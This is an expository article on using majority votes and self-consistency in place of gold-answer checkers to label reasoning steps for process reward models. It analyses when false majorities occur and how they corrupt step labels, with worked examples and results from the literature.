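# Majority votes and self-consistency as substitutes for answer checkers when labeling reasoning steps

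## Answer checkers, step labels and voting

Large language models solve multi-step problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Training can improve those steps, but it needs a signal that separates good solutions from bad ones. In school and competition mathematics, this signal is easy to get because each question comes with a gold answer, a reference answer that people accept as correct, and a short program can compare it with the model's final answer. Test suites do the same for code, and proof checkers do it for formal proofs. These are all answer checkers, which decide from outside the model whether a final answer is correct.

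Plenty of questions have no answer checker. A common workaround is to sample many solutions from the model and treat the most frequent final answer as correct. This majority answer can be used to grade whole solutions or, with more work, their individual steps. Most experiments that train on such grades use small open models and mathematics benchmarks, so much less is known about other subjects and the largest models.

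### Grading answers and grading steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with integer answers. They trained one version of their 70-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions written by people, and another on the model's own solutions that had reached the right answer. With a majority vote over 96 samples at test time, the two versions had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% and 23.5%.

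Their reasoning differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating model's solutions and in 19.8% of the other model's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object, and 31.7% if one objection were enough. Some gap is unsurprising, since an answer checker checks only the final answer, which can be correct because two errors cancel out or a guess is right.

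To apply either kind of feedback at scale, researchers usually train a second model to predict it. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from a verdict on the whole solution, which an answer checker can supply automatically. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels. A step label is a mark or score for one step or, more exactly, for the prefix ending in that step, which is the question plus the steps so far. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly describes the usual training set as solutions paired with the position of the first wrong step. Steps after an error are awkward to grade because valid algebra on a wrong number is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

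In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did this on a much larger scale. They collected 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a competition-level benchmark, and released them as PRM800K. Their process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. When the PRM picked the best of many candidate solutions, its choice was right on 78.2% of the test problems. It clearly beat both an outcome reward model (ORM) and a plain majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. The drawback is that 800,000 judgments by people who can follow competition mathematics are expensive.

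### Step labels without human annotators

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. They define a good step as one that has the potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate this potential by trying. Take a prefix and let a model finish the solution $K$ times. Each finished solution is a rollout, the general name for one complete solution sampled from a model, whether it starts from the bare question or from a partial solution. Compare each final answer $a_k$ with the gold answer $a^*$. The step then gets one of two labels:

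$$\text{soft} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad \text{hard} = \max_{k}\, \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If three of eight rollouts reach the gold answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, because a single success is enough. If none do, both labels are 0. The method is called Monte Carlo step labeling because statisticians call an estimate made by repeated sampling a Monte Carlo estimate. It uses the answer checker only for the comparison $a_k = a^*$, and the rest is sampling and counting.

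*Math-Shepherd* used eight rollouts per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. A ten-step solution takes some eighty rollouts, which is a lot of computation but still far cheaper than human labor. A PRM trained on these labels was then used to reward Mistral-7B, a small open model, for each reasoning step during reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Rewards from an ORM raised the same model's accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step labels added roughly two points on each benchmark.

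The team checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found the hard labels 86% accurate with four rollouts. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, because with enough attempts some rollout will reach the gold answer even from a bad prefix. Soft labels moved closer to the human judgments with more rollouts, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of labels performed about equally well.

Monte Carlo labels are less accurate on harder problems. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven different models to produce the rollouts. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 66.5%, and the larger models did no better than the small ones. They argue that a Monte Carlo label reflects the sampling model as well as the prefix. A strong model can correct a wrong step later, so that the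 step is labeled correct, while a weak model can make a mistake after a correct step, so that the step is labeled wrong. These errors occur even when the rollouts are checked against the gold answer, so labels based on a majority answer inherit them, in addition to any errors from the vote itself.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for the resulting PRMs. It contains 3,400 model-written solutions, mostly to competition problems, in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step or found none. A model has to locate that step or declare the solution sound. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

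Xie and colleagues report that PRMs trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels average between 26.6 and 31.5 on this score, while GPT-4o, a general model prompted to criticize the solutions, gets 61.9. These PRMs fail mostly by missing errors. On the hardest quarter of the benchmark, the Math-Shepherd PRM recognized 73.0% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 14.2% of the flawed ones. Better supervision helps a great deal. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose developers filtered their Monte Carlo labels, reaches 73.5, and it still had the best overall result in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

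The expert marks also show how often answer checking misses a wrong step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. On hard questions, then, matching even a perfect gold answer is rather weak evidence that the steps are correct.

### From choosing an answer to training on it

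Majority voting began as a way of using a model, with no training involved. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each question, discarded the reasoning, and returned the most frequent final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $m$ is the number of samples. The word "majority" is loose here, since $\hat a$ needs only more votes than any rival and may have well under half. The method, which they named self-consistency, raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The much weaker UL2-20B gained only about three points, from 4.1% to 7.3%.

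Self-consistency relies on the hypothesis that wrong solutions scatter over many different answers, while different correct lines of reasoning reach the same one. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. The model's single most likely solution left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Of two sampled solutions, one subtracted both stretches from 60 and the other located the second stop at mile 45, and both arrived at 25.

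Wang and colleagues also found that the vote share, the fraction of samples that give the majority answer, correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, so a low share could signal that the majority answer is wrong. They suggested using the vote to produce training data, but noted that the final answer has to come from a fixed set. Voting on free text would first require a way to decide whether two answers agree, such as semantic clustering, which groups differently worded answers that mean the same.

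Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, took up the suggestion about training data. They sampled 32 solutions per question from a 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, found the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on every solution that ended in it, without consulting the gold answers. In one of their examples, a restaurant bill has a \$10 appetizer, four \$20 entrees and a 20% tip. Two of three sampled solutions arrive at \$108, while the third leaves out the appetizer and arrives at \$96. The two \$108 solutions go into the training set, and the third is discarded.

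On GSM8K, training raised accuracy with voting at test time from 74.4% to 82.1%. Accuracy with a single solution rose more, from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost matching the original model's accuracy with voting. The trained model could therefore get most of the original benefit of voting from a single solution. Accuracy also rose on benchmarks of commonsense questions and of logical relations between sentences, so the effect was not limited to arithmetic.

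Huang and colleagues say the voted answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". A wrong majority answer, or false majority, puts wrong solutions into the training set. Their defense is that false majorities on GSM8K tended to have small vote shares, so they add few solutions to the training data. This argument holds only if the model's samples disagree widely when the majority answer is wrong. If 30 of 32 samples share the same mistake, all 30 are added, giving that question as much weight as one the model answers well. The filter also doesn't check the steps, so it keeps solutions that reach the majority answer through bad reasoning.

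Fine-tuning of this kind only imitates the solutions it keeps. Most later work uses reinforcement learning, which also makes poor solutions less likely. The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of solutions (64 in that work), and each solution $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, while limiting how much the model changes in one update. Suppose an answer checker gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and two solutions out of eight are right. The average is 0.25, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight receive the same reward,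 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Older methods needed a second large network to estimate the expected reward, which GRPO replaces with the group average. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a PRM supplies a reward for every step.

### Questions without a gold answer

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that recipes with an answer checker need an answer key or test suite for every new training question, and that these are expensive to write in expert fields. Some questions, such as open questions in science, have no reference answer until somebody settles them. Lightman and colleagues already expected in 2023 that more complex domains would lack easily checked final answers.

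Individual steps are harder to label in long agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions with software tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action in these tasks is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. This is the Monte Carlo idea again, and it requires a person or system to judge the outcome.

New mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof of a theorem nobody has proved before. But Yang and colleagues observe that the checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematician had in mind. It also can't check a model's reasoning when it is written in ordinary prose.

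In such cases researchers replace the gold answer $a^*$ with the majority answer $\hat a$, which takes one line of code. In Monte Carlo labeling, the comparison becomes $a_k = \hat a$. In GRPO, a solution gets a reward of 1 if it ends in $\hat a$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) when the training questions have no labels. The result for each solution is now a pseudo-outcome, meaning that it is based on a comparison with the majority answer instead of the gold answer. A gold answer stays the same throughout training, but a majority answer comes from the model's own samples, so it can change whenever the model does and it repeats any mistake that most of the samples share.

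## When the most common answer is the correct one

For a given question, prompt and sampling temperature, each solution a model samples has a fixed probability $q(a)$ of ending in answer $a$. As the number of samples grows, the majority answer converges to the most probable answer, $a_\infty$, so a large vote is right exactly when $a_\infty$ is the gold answer.

Single-sample accuracy alone doesn't show whether a majority vote will pick the correct answer. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. On the first, its errors are spread over twelve wrong answers, each with a 5% chance. Among 64 samples, the correct answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer about 3, so the vote almost never fails. On the second, one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, and the remaining 15% is spread over other wrong answers. The leading wrong answer is expected to get about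 29 votes to the correct answer's 26, and the vote is right only about a third of the time, which is worse than taking one sample. With 1,000 samples, the vote is right about 4% of the time.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes an extreme case in which an answer given by 20% of the samples still wins the vote if the other 80% all give different answers.

How many samples the vote needs depends on the margin $\gamma$, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a proof that, with $K$ independent samples and $N$ possible answers, the vote returns $a_\infty$ with probability at least

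$$1 - (N-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. The formula gives a conservative lower bound. For the question with scattered errors ($\gamma = 0.35$, $K = 64$), the bound is only 76%, while the actual probability is above 99.9%. More importantly, the formula doesn't include the gold answer, so it only bounds the probability that the vote finds the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

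### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual justification for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form, in which a group chooses between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, the probability that the majority is right falls toward 0 as the group grows.

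Independence is the premise that usually fails for human voters. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar will mislead many of them at once. Considering only cases with the same evidence can restore independence, because the evidence then no longer varies. But in some of those cases the evidence will be misleading, and each juror will be more likely wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because choosing cases to make one premise plausible tends to make the other implausible.

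Samples from a language model are independent once the question, prompt and weights are fixed, because each sample uses fresh random numbers and none affects another. The competence condition can still fail on questions where the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the correct one.

A model's samples make correlated errors across a benchmark, but not on a single question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four fifths of a set of two-choice questions, and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 76%, so a random sample is wrong 24% of the time. But if one sample for a question is wrong, a second sample for the same question is wrong 57% of the time, because the first error is evidence that the question is one the model usually gets wrong. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the 76% average would predict a near-perfect majority vote. The vote's actual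 accuracy levels off at 80%, because the model's most common answer is wrong on one question in five, and taking more samples doesn't change that.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this on real data. They ran five open models four times on each question with 32 votes per run, estimated each model's preferences among wrong answers from three of the runs, and simulated independent draws from those preferences. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement observed in held-out runs where the majority answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, it reproduced 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions but only 59–78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people who had each written their own prompt, so the preferences probably differed from run to run. When the simulation allowed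 for such differences, it produced more than enough additional agreement to close the gap on the mathematics questions. Since every GPT-4.1 run came from this collection, the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure.

Under more defensible premises, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a weaker version of the theorem, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the competence premise is that voters' reliability exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, voters must be 60% reliable at least as often as they are 40% reliable. An easy benchmark will usually satisfy this premise, but a hard one may not, and then more votes can lower even the average accuracy.

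### Population bias and finite-sample variation

A false majority can therefore arise in two ways: the model's favorite answer is wrong, or the favorite is right but happened to lose this particular vote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two exactly for questions with only two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one sample is correct and $m$ the number of samples. They define

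- $B$, the population-majority bias, which is 1 if $a_\infty$ is wrong and 0 if it is right;
- $V$, the finite-sample variation, which is the probability that the majority answer among $m$ samples differs from $a_\infty$;
- $U$, the probability that the majority answer is wrong.

If $a_\infty$ is right, the vote is wrong whenever it misses $a_\infty$, so $U = V$. If $a_\infty$ is wrong, the vote is wrong whenever it finds $a_\infty$, so $U = 1 - V$. One formula covers both cases:

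$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V, \qquad V \le e^{-2mg^2}, \qquad g = \left|\rho - \tfrac12\right|.$$

The margin $g$ here is the distance from one half, which is half the gap between the two answers' probabilities. With 64 samples, a common number in test-time reinforcement learning, the bound on $V$ is $e^{-1.28} \approx 0.28$ for $g = 0.1$ and $e^{-5.12} \approx 0.006$ for $g = 0.2$.

| Probability that one sample is correct | $B$ | Bound on $V$ | Probability of a false majority, $U$ |
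|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.006 | at most 0.006 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | at most 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 | at least 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.006 | at least 0.994 |

The bound is again loose. At $\rho = 0.6$, the exact chance of a false majority is about 5% if a coin flip settles ties. Wang and colleagues assume an odd $m$ to rule out ties, but the bound also holds for 64 samples, even if every tie counts as a failure.

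More samples shrink $V$ exponentially but don't change $B$. When $B$ is 1, shrinking $V$ makes a correct majority less likely, because the majority can be correct only if the vote misses the model's most likely answer. If every question in a training set has a margin of at least $g$, the expected share of false majorities is within $e^{-2mg^2}$ of the share of questions with $B = 1$. Label accuracy, the fraction of questions whose majority answer is correct, therefore has a ceiling that more sampling can't raise for a given model.

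Assuming only two possible answers is a strong simplification for mathematics, where wrong answers are unlimited. With more than two, the threshold of one half no longer applies, as the example with twelve scattered errors shows. Part of the formula also fails, because if the favorite is wrong and loses the vote, another wrong answer may win, so $U$ can exceed $1 - V$. But the conclusion about sampling still holds, because $V$ still goes to zero and $B$ still doesn't change.

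Wang and colleagues also point out that $B$ generally can't be identified without outside supervision. If 45 of 64 samples on a two-choice question give A and 19 give B, the counts are good evidence that the model is more likely to answer A. But we would expect the same counts whether A is correct and the model is 70% accurate, or B is correct and the model is 30% accurate. More samples would let us estimate the 70% more precisely, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right. To choose the first, we have to know that the model is usually right on questions of this kind, which we can learn only from questions with gold answers or some other source outside the vote.

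### Vote share as a measure of confidence

Vote share directly measures how stable the majority answer is, but only indirectly measures whether that answer is correct. The more often the model's samples concentrate on a wrong answer, the less reliably vote share indicates correctness.

On easier material, vote share is a good indicator of whether the most common answer is correct. The original work on self-consistency found a strong correlation between vote share and accuracy on GSM8K. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) describes vote share as having built-in calibration on short-answer tasks such as MATH and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, meaning that accuracy rises with the share.

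Harder questions give a much less flattering result. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between vote share and whether the majority answer was correct lay between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation. Here are the results for the two larger models, which answered the same questions:

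| Model and benchmark | Mean vote share | Accuracy of the majority answer | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA Diamond | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, AIME | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

On GPQA, GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but its answers were no more accurate. Its most common answer had a vote share of at least 0.8 on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut its error rate at the same level of agreement from 39% to 28%. Ding repeated the measurement on a small scale with three newer Claude models (48 questions, ten samples each). Error rates at a vote share of 0.8 or more were 43% for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7, so the largest model's high-agreement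 answers were again not the most reliable. Some GPQA questions appear to have a wrong or ambiguous answer key, which inflates all these error rates somewhat.

Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions is unrelated to their content. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, the majority accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, and both models picked option D too rarely in any order. The sample is small and the uncertainty intervals overlap. Still, a preference for certain letters would produce agreement without reasoning, which is a reason to treat vote share more cautiously on multiple-choice questions than on open mathematics.

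Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two older small models on all of GPQA Diamond. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-7B was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so a high vote share did not make the majority answer more likely to be right. However, that model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it is a poor test of subtler effects.

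In the same experiment, voting raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the individual questions, respectively. The theory predicts this for a hard benchmark. If a model is right 25% of the time on a question and its most common answer is wrong, voting reduces its accuracy on that question to roughly zero, a loss of 25 points. If it is right 40% of the time and its most common answer is correct, voting gains 60 points. A few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses, and the largest gains in the data were 66 and 70 points. Someone who only wants a higher test score may accept this trade, but it is less attractive to someone who wants training labels, because most of the questions now have a wrong label.

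Zhang and colleagues measured how often a correct majority has a higher vote share than a wrong one. This probability, known as the AUROC, was between 0.61 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Filtering by vote share therefore removes more bad labels than good ones, but it can't be relied on to remove all the bad ones.

### False majorities on harder questions

The share of labels that are initially wrong varies greatly with problem difficulty. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a 16-sample vote on AIME 2024, AMC (an easier competition set) and MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH). The votes come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model used in many of the training experiments. The false-majority rate is 100% minus the vote's accuracy.

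| Benchmark | Accuracy of one solution | Accuracy of the majority answer | False majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | about 51% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | about 81% |

Voting improves accuracy a lot on all three benchmarks and more than doubles it on AIME, but it still produces wrong labels for four fifths of the AIME problems. The gap between the first two columns also varies by benchmark. On MATH-500, a single solution is right only a third of the time, but the wrong answers differ enough from one another that the correct answer wins the vote on nearly two thirds of the problems.

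The rate of false majorities depends on both the model and the benchmark, and stronger models have far lower rates. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested four open models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. On MATH-500, a single sample was correct 94.8% to 96.4% of the time, and voting over eight samples added about one point. That leaves false majorities on some 3% or 4% of problems, instead of 35%. However, problems without an answer key tend to be harder than MATH-500, so the low figure probably doesn't apply to them.

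### Errors that a model repeats

False majorities matter most when their vote share is near 1, because nothing in the samples distinguishes them from well-known facts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined the extreme case. They took the model's most likely response to a question, drew 15 more at random, and called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 responses meant the same thing. They called errors that varied between samples inconsistent.

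They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Larger models were therefore more accurate overall, but voting would miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

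Tan and colleagues then tested whether standard methods could detect these errors. One method, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, it separated inconsistent errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A low score was almost inevitable, because the samples for a self-consistent error all agree by definition, while the samples for many correct answers vary at least a little. A classifier that used the model's internal activations did better, but it was also less accurate on self-consistent errors. These errors often differ between models, which is why votes are taken across several models.

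Long reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a reasoning phase from the same weights. For each question with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ gave the wrong answer $a$, the experiment computed the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples coincide:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

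For the two 40% questions at the start of this section, $C$ would be about 0.08 for the one with twelve scattered errors and at least 0.56 for the one with a dominant wrong answer. Switching reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.13. For the smaller model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase was nearly as large when Althoubi compared only questions on which both modes made at least two errors. This suggests that most of the increase doesn't come from reasoning models failing only on the hardest questions, which might attract a common error in either mode.

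Reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37% to 14%, averaged over the ten comparisons, so it doesn't necessarily make voting worse overall. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly canceled, and an eight-sample vote recovered about a quarter of the available improvement for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Nobody has established why models settle on particular wrong answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause is common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they tested neither explanation. GPQA's question writers also deliberately made the wrong options plausible. The pattern appears in larger models too. Bahuguna cites another group's measurements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, which the models answered correctly about 90% of the time. When the group reworded the questions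 without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors kept a consistency of at least 0.8, and more than three quarters of those were identical under every wording.

A minimum vote share can't remove self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because no answer has a higher vote share. Raising the minimum first removes wrong answers that won by smaller majorities, so the wrong labels that remain are increasingly self-consistent errors.

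## Labeling steps by whether they lead to the majority answer

To label steps without a gold answer, researchers can first take a vote over a batch of complete solutions, which gives the majority answer $\hat a$. From each prefix of each solution, the model then writes $K$ continuations, and the prefix gets a score equal to the fraction of them that end in $\hat a$. Finally, a PRM learns to predict these scores from the question and the steps so far. If the continuations of a prefix $p$ end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, the gold-answer score and the vote-based score are

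$$s_{\text{gold}}(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad s_{\text{vote}}(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = \hat a].$$

When the majority answer is correct, the two scores are identical, so the vote adds error only on questions where the majority is wrong. The vote takes little extra computation because it can use the same solutions whose steps need labels. All prefixes for a question must be scored against the same majority answer. If each prefix had its own, a mistake that always led to the same wrong answer would get a perfect score.

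### How a false majority reverses step scores

Suppose three couples meet at a party, and everyone shakes hands once with everybody except their partner. Each of the six people shakes four hands, and multiplying 6 × 4 counts every handshake twice, so there are 6 × 4 / 2 = 12 handshakes. Suppose also that a model often fails to exclude partners and calculates 6 × 5 / 2 = 15, and 15 wins the vote. The table shows invented counts for three possible second steps, with ten continuations each.

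| Second step | Ending in 12 | Ending in 15 | Ending in another answer | Gold score | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person shakes four hands (valid) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Each person shakes five hands | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Choose three people out of six | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The four-hands step scores far higher than the five-hands step when the target is 12, but lower when the target is 15, and a PRM trained on the latter scores would learn to prefer overlooking the partners. The choose-three step is also wrong, but it leads to 20, so it scores 0 with either target. A false majority raises the scores of mistakes that lead to it and leaves the scores of other mistakes correctly low. The same is true of rewards for whole solutions, which matters in test-time reinforcement learning.

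The answer 15 can win the vote even though the valid step usually leads to 12, because an answer's overall probability is an average over the steps the model might take, weighted by how often it takes them. If the model writes the four-hands step 30% of the time, the five-hands step 50% and the choose-three step 20%, complete solutions end in 15 with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.48 and in 12 with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The vote is wrong here because the model writes the incorrect five-hands step most often, and the resulting labels reward that step.

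In general, as in the example, no continuation can end in both $a^*$ and a different $\hat a$, so under a false majority $s_{\text{gold}}(p) + s_{\text{vote}}(p) \le 1$. Any step that leads to the correct answer more than half the time therefore has a vote score below one half. If a question has only two possible answers, the vote score is one minus the gold score, and a false majority reverses the order of every pair of steps whose scores differ. A false majority does less harm when a question has many possible answers, because some wrong steps lead to neither $a^*$ nor $\hat a$.

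Hard labels, which count a step as correct if any continuation reaches the target, partly hide the reversal. With 15 as the target, the four-hands step still gets a 1 because one of its continuations ends in 15. The five-hands step also gets a 1, so the two are tied and only one of the three labels is wrong. But the tie depends on chance. If the four-hands step has a 10% chance of leading to 15, the probability that at least one continuation ends there is 65% with ten continuations and 34% with four. If none does, the valid step gets a 0 and the reversal is complete.

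Stricter cutoffs bring the reversal back. *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (2024) counts a step as correct only if the number of successful continuations exceeds a threshold $\delta$. In the example, any $\delta$ from 1 to 8 labels the valid step 0 and the five-hands step 1. *ReARTeR* (2025) trains a PRM for questions that require looking up documents. It labels a step correct if its Monte Carlo score is above 0.5, which would have the same effect. Both methods use gold answers, and a stricter cutoff makes sense with gold answers because it excludes bad steps that occasionally lead to the right answer.

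Hard labels can also put the first error in the wrong place. The first error is commonly taken to be the first step from which no continuation succeeds. In a correct solution to the handshake problem, the four-hands step might pass, but hardly any continuation will end in 15 after the step 6 × 4 / 2 = 12. That correct calculation is then labeled as the first error. A solution with 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 appears to have no errors.

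How much of this a PRM learns depends partly on the share of training questions with a false majority. Suppose the same two kinds of step occur across many questions, with the scores in the table, and the PRM can't distinguish the questions with false majorities from the rest. It will then learn roughly the average label for each kind of step. At the 35% rate of false majorities that the small Qwen model had on MATH-500, valid steps average about 0.56 and mistaken ones 0.32, so valid steps still score higher. At the 81% rate it had on AIME 2024, valid steps average 0.23 and mistaken ones 0.73. The order flips at 50%. This calculation is probably optimistic, because real mistakes vary more than it assumes, and a PRM that sees the question may well learn which misconceptions lead to the majority answer on which kinds of problem.

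### Errors that remain with a gold answer

Replacing every false majority with the gold answer would not remove the errors caused by the model that writes the continuations. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a prefix wrong as soon as one of its steps is false or doesn't follow from what came before, and the prefix stays wrong whatever comes next. But a Monte Carlo score can rise again after a mistake. If a strong model continues from the five-hands step and corrects for the partners by subtracting three handshakes from 15, the mistaken step gets a gold score above zero.

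In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often Monte Carlo labels place the first error too early or too late. They had small Qwen and Llama models write eight continuations from every step in ProcessBench, took the first step without a successful continuation as the error, and compared its position with that of the error marked by human experts. When the Monte Carlo error came too early, the question was usually one the model rarely solved, so it failed even from a correct prefix. When it came too late, the model had at first recovered from the real error and failed only after further ones. The late errors were mostly on questions the model solved often for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which fits its greater ability to correct itself, but were spread more evenly for Llama-3.1-8B.

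To make a step's score depend less on the model, Ding and colleagues divide it by the fraction of complete solutions in which the model reaches the gold answer, and cap the result at 1. If the model succeeds 30% of the time from a given prefix and 40% of the time on the whole question, the step gets 0.75. They apply this to steps close to the first apparent error and use hard labels elsewhere. They also select questions that the model solves fairly often. Trained on 101,000 samples labeled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and cleaned this way, their PRM performed about as well as one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. It outperformed that PRM after they added 97,000 samples labeled by models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

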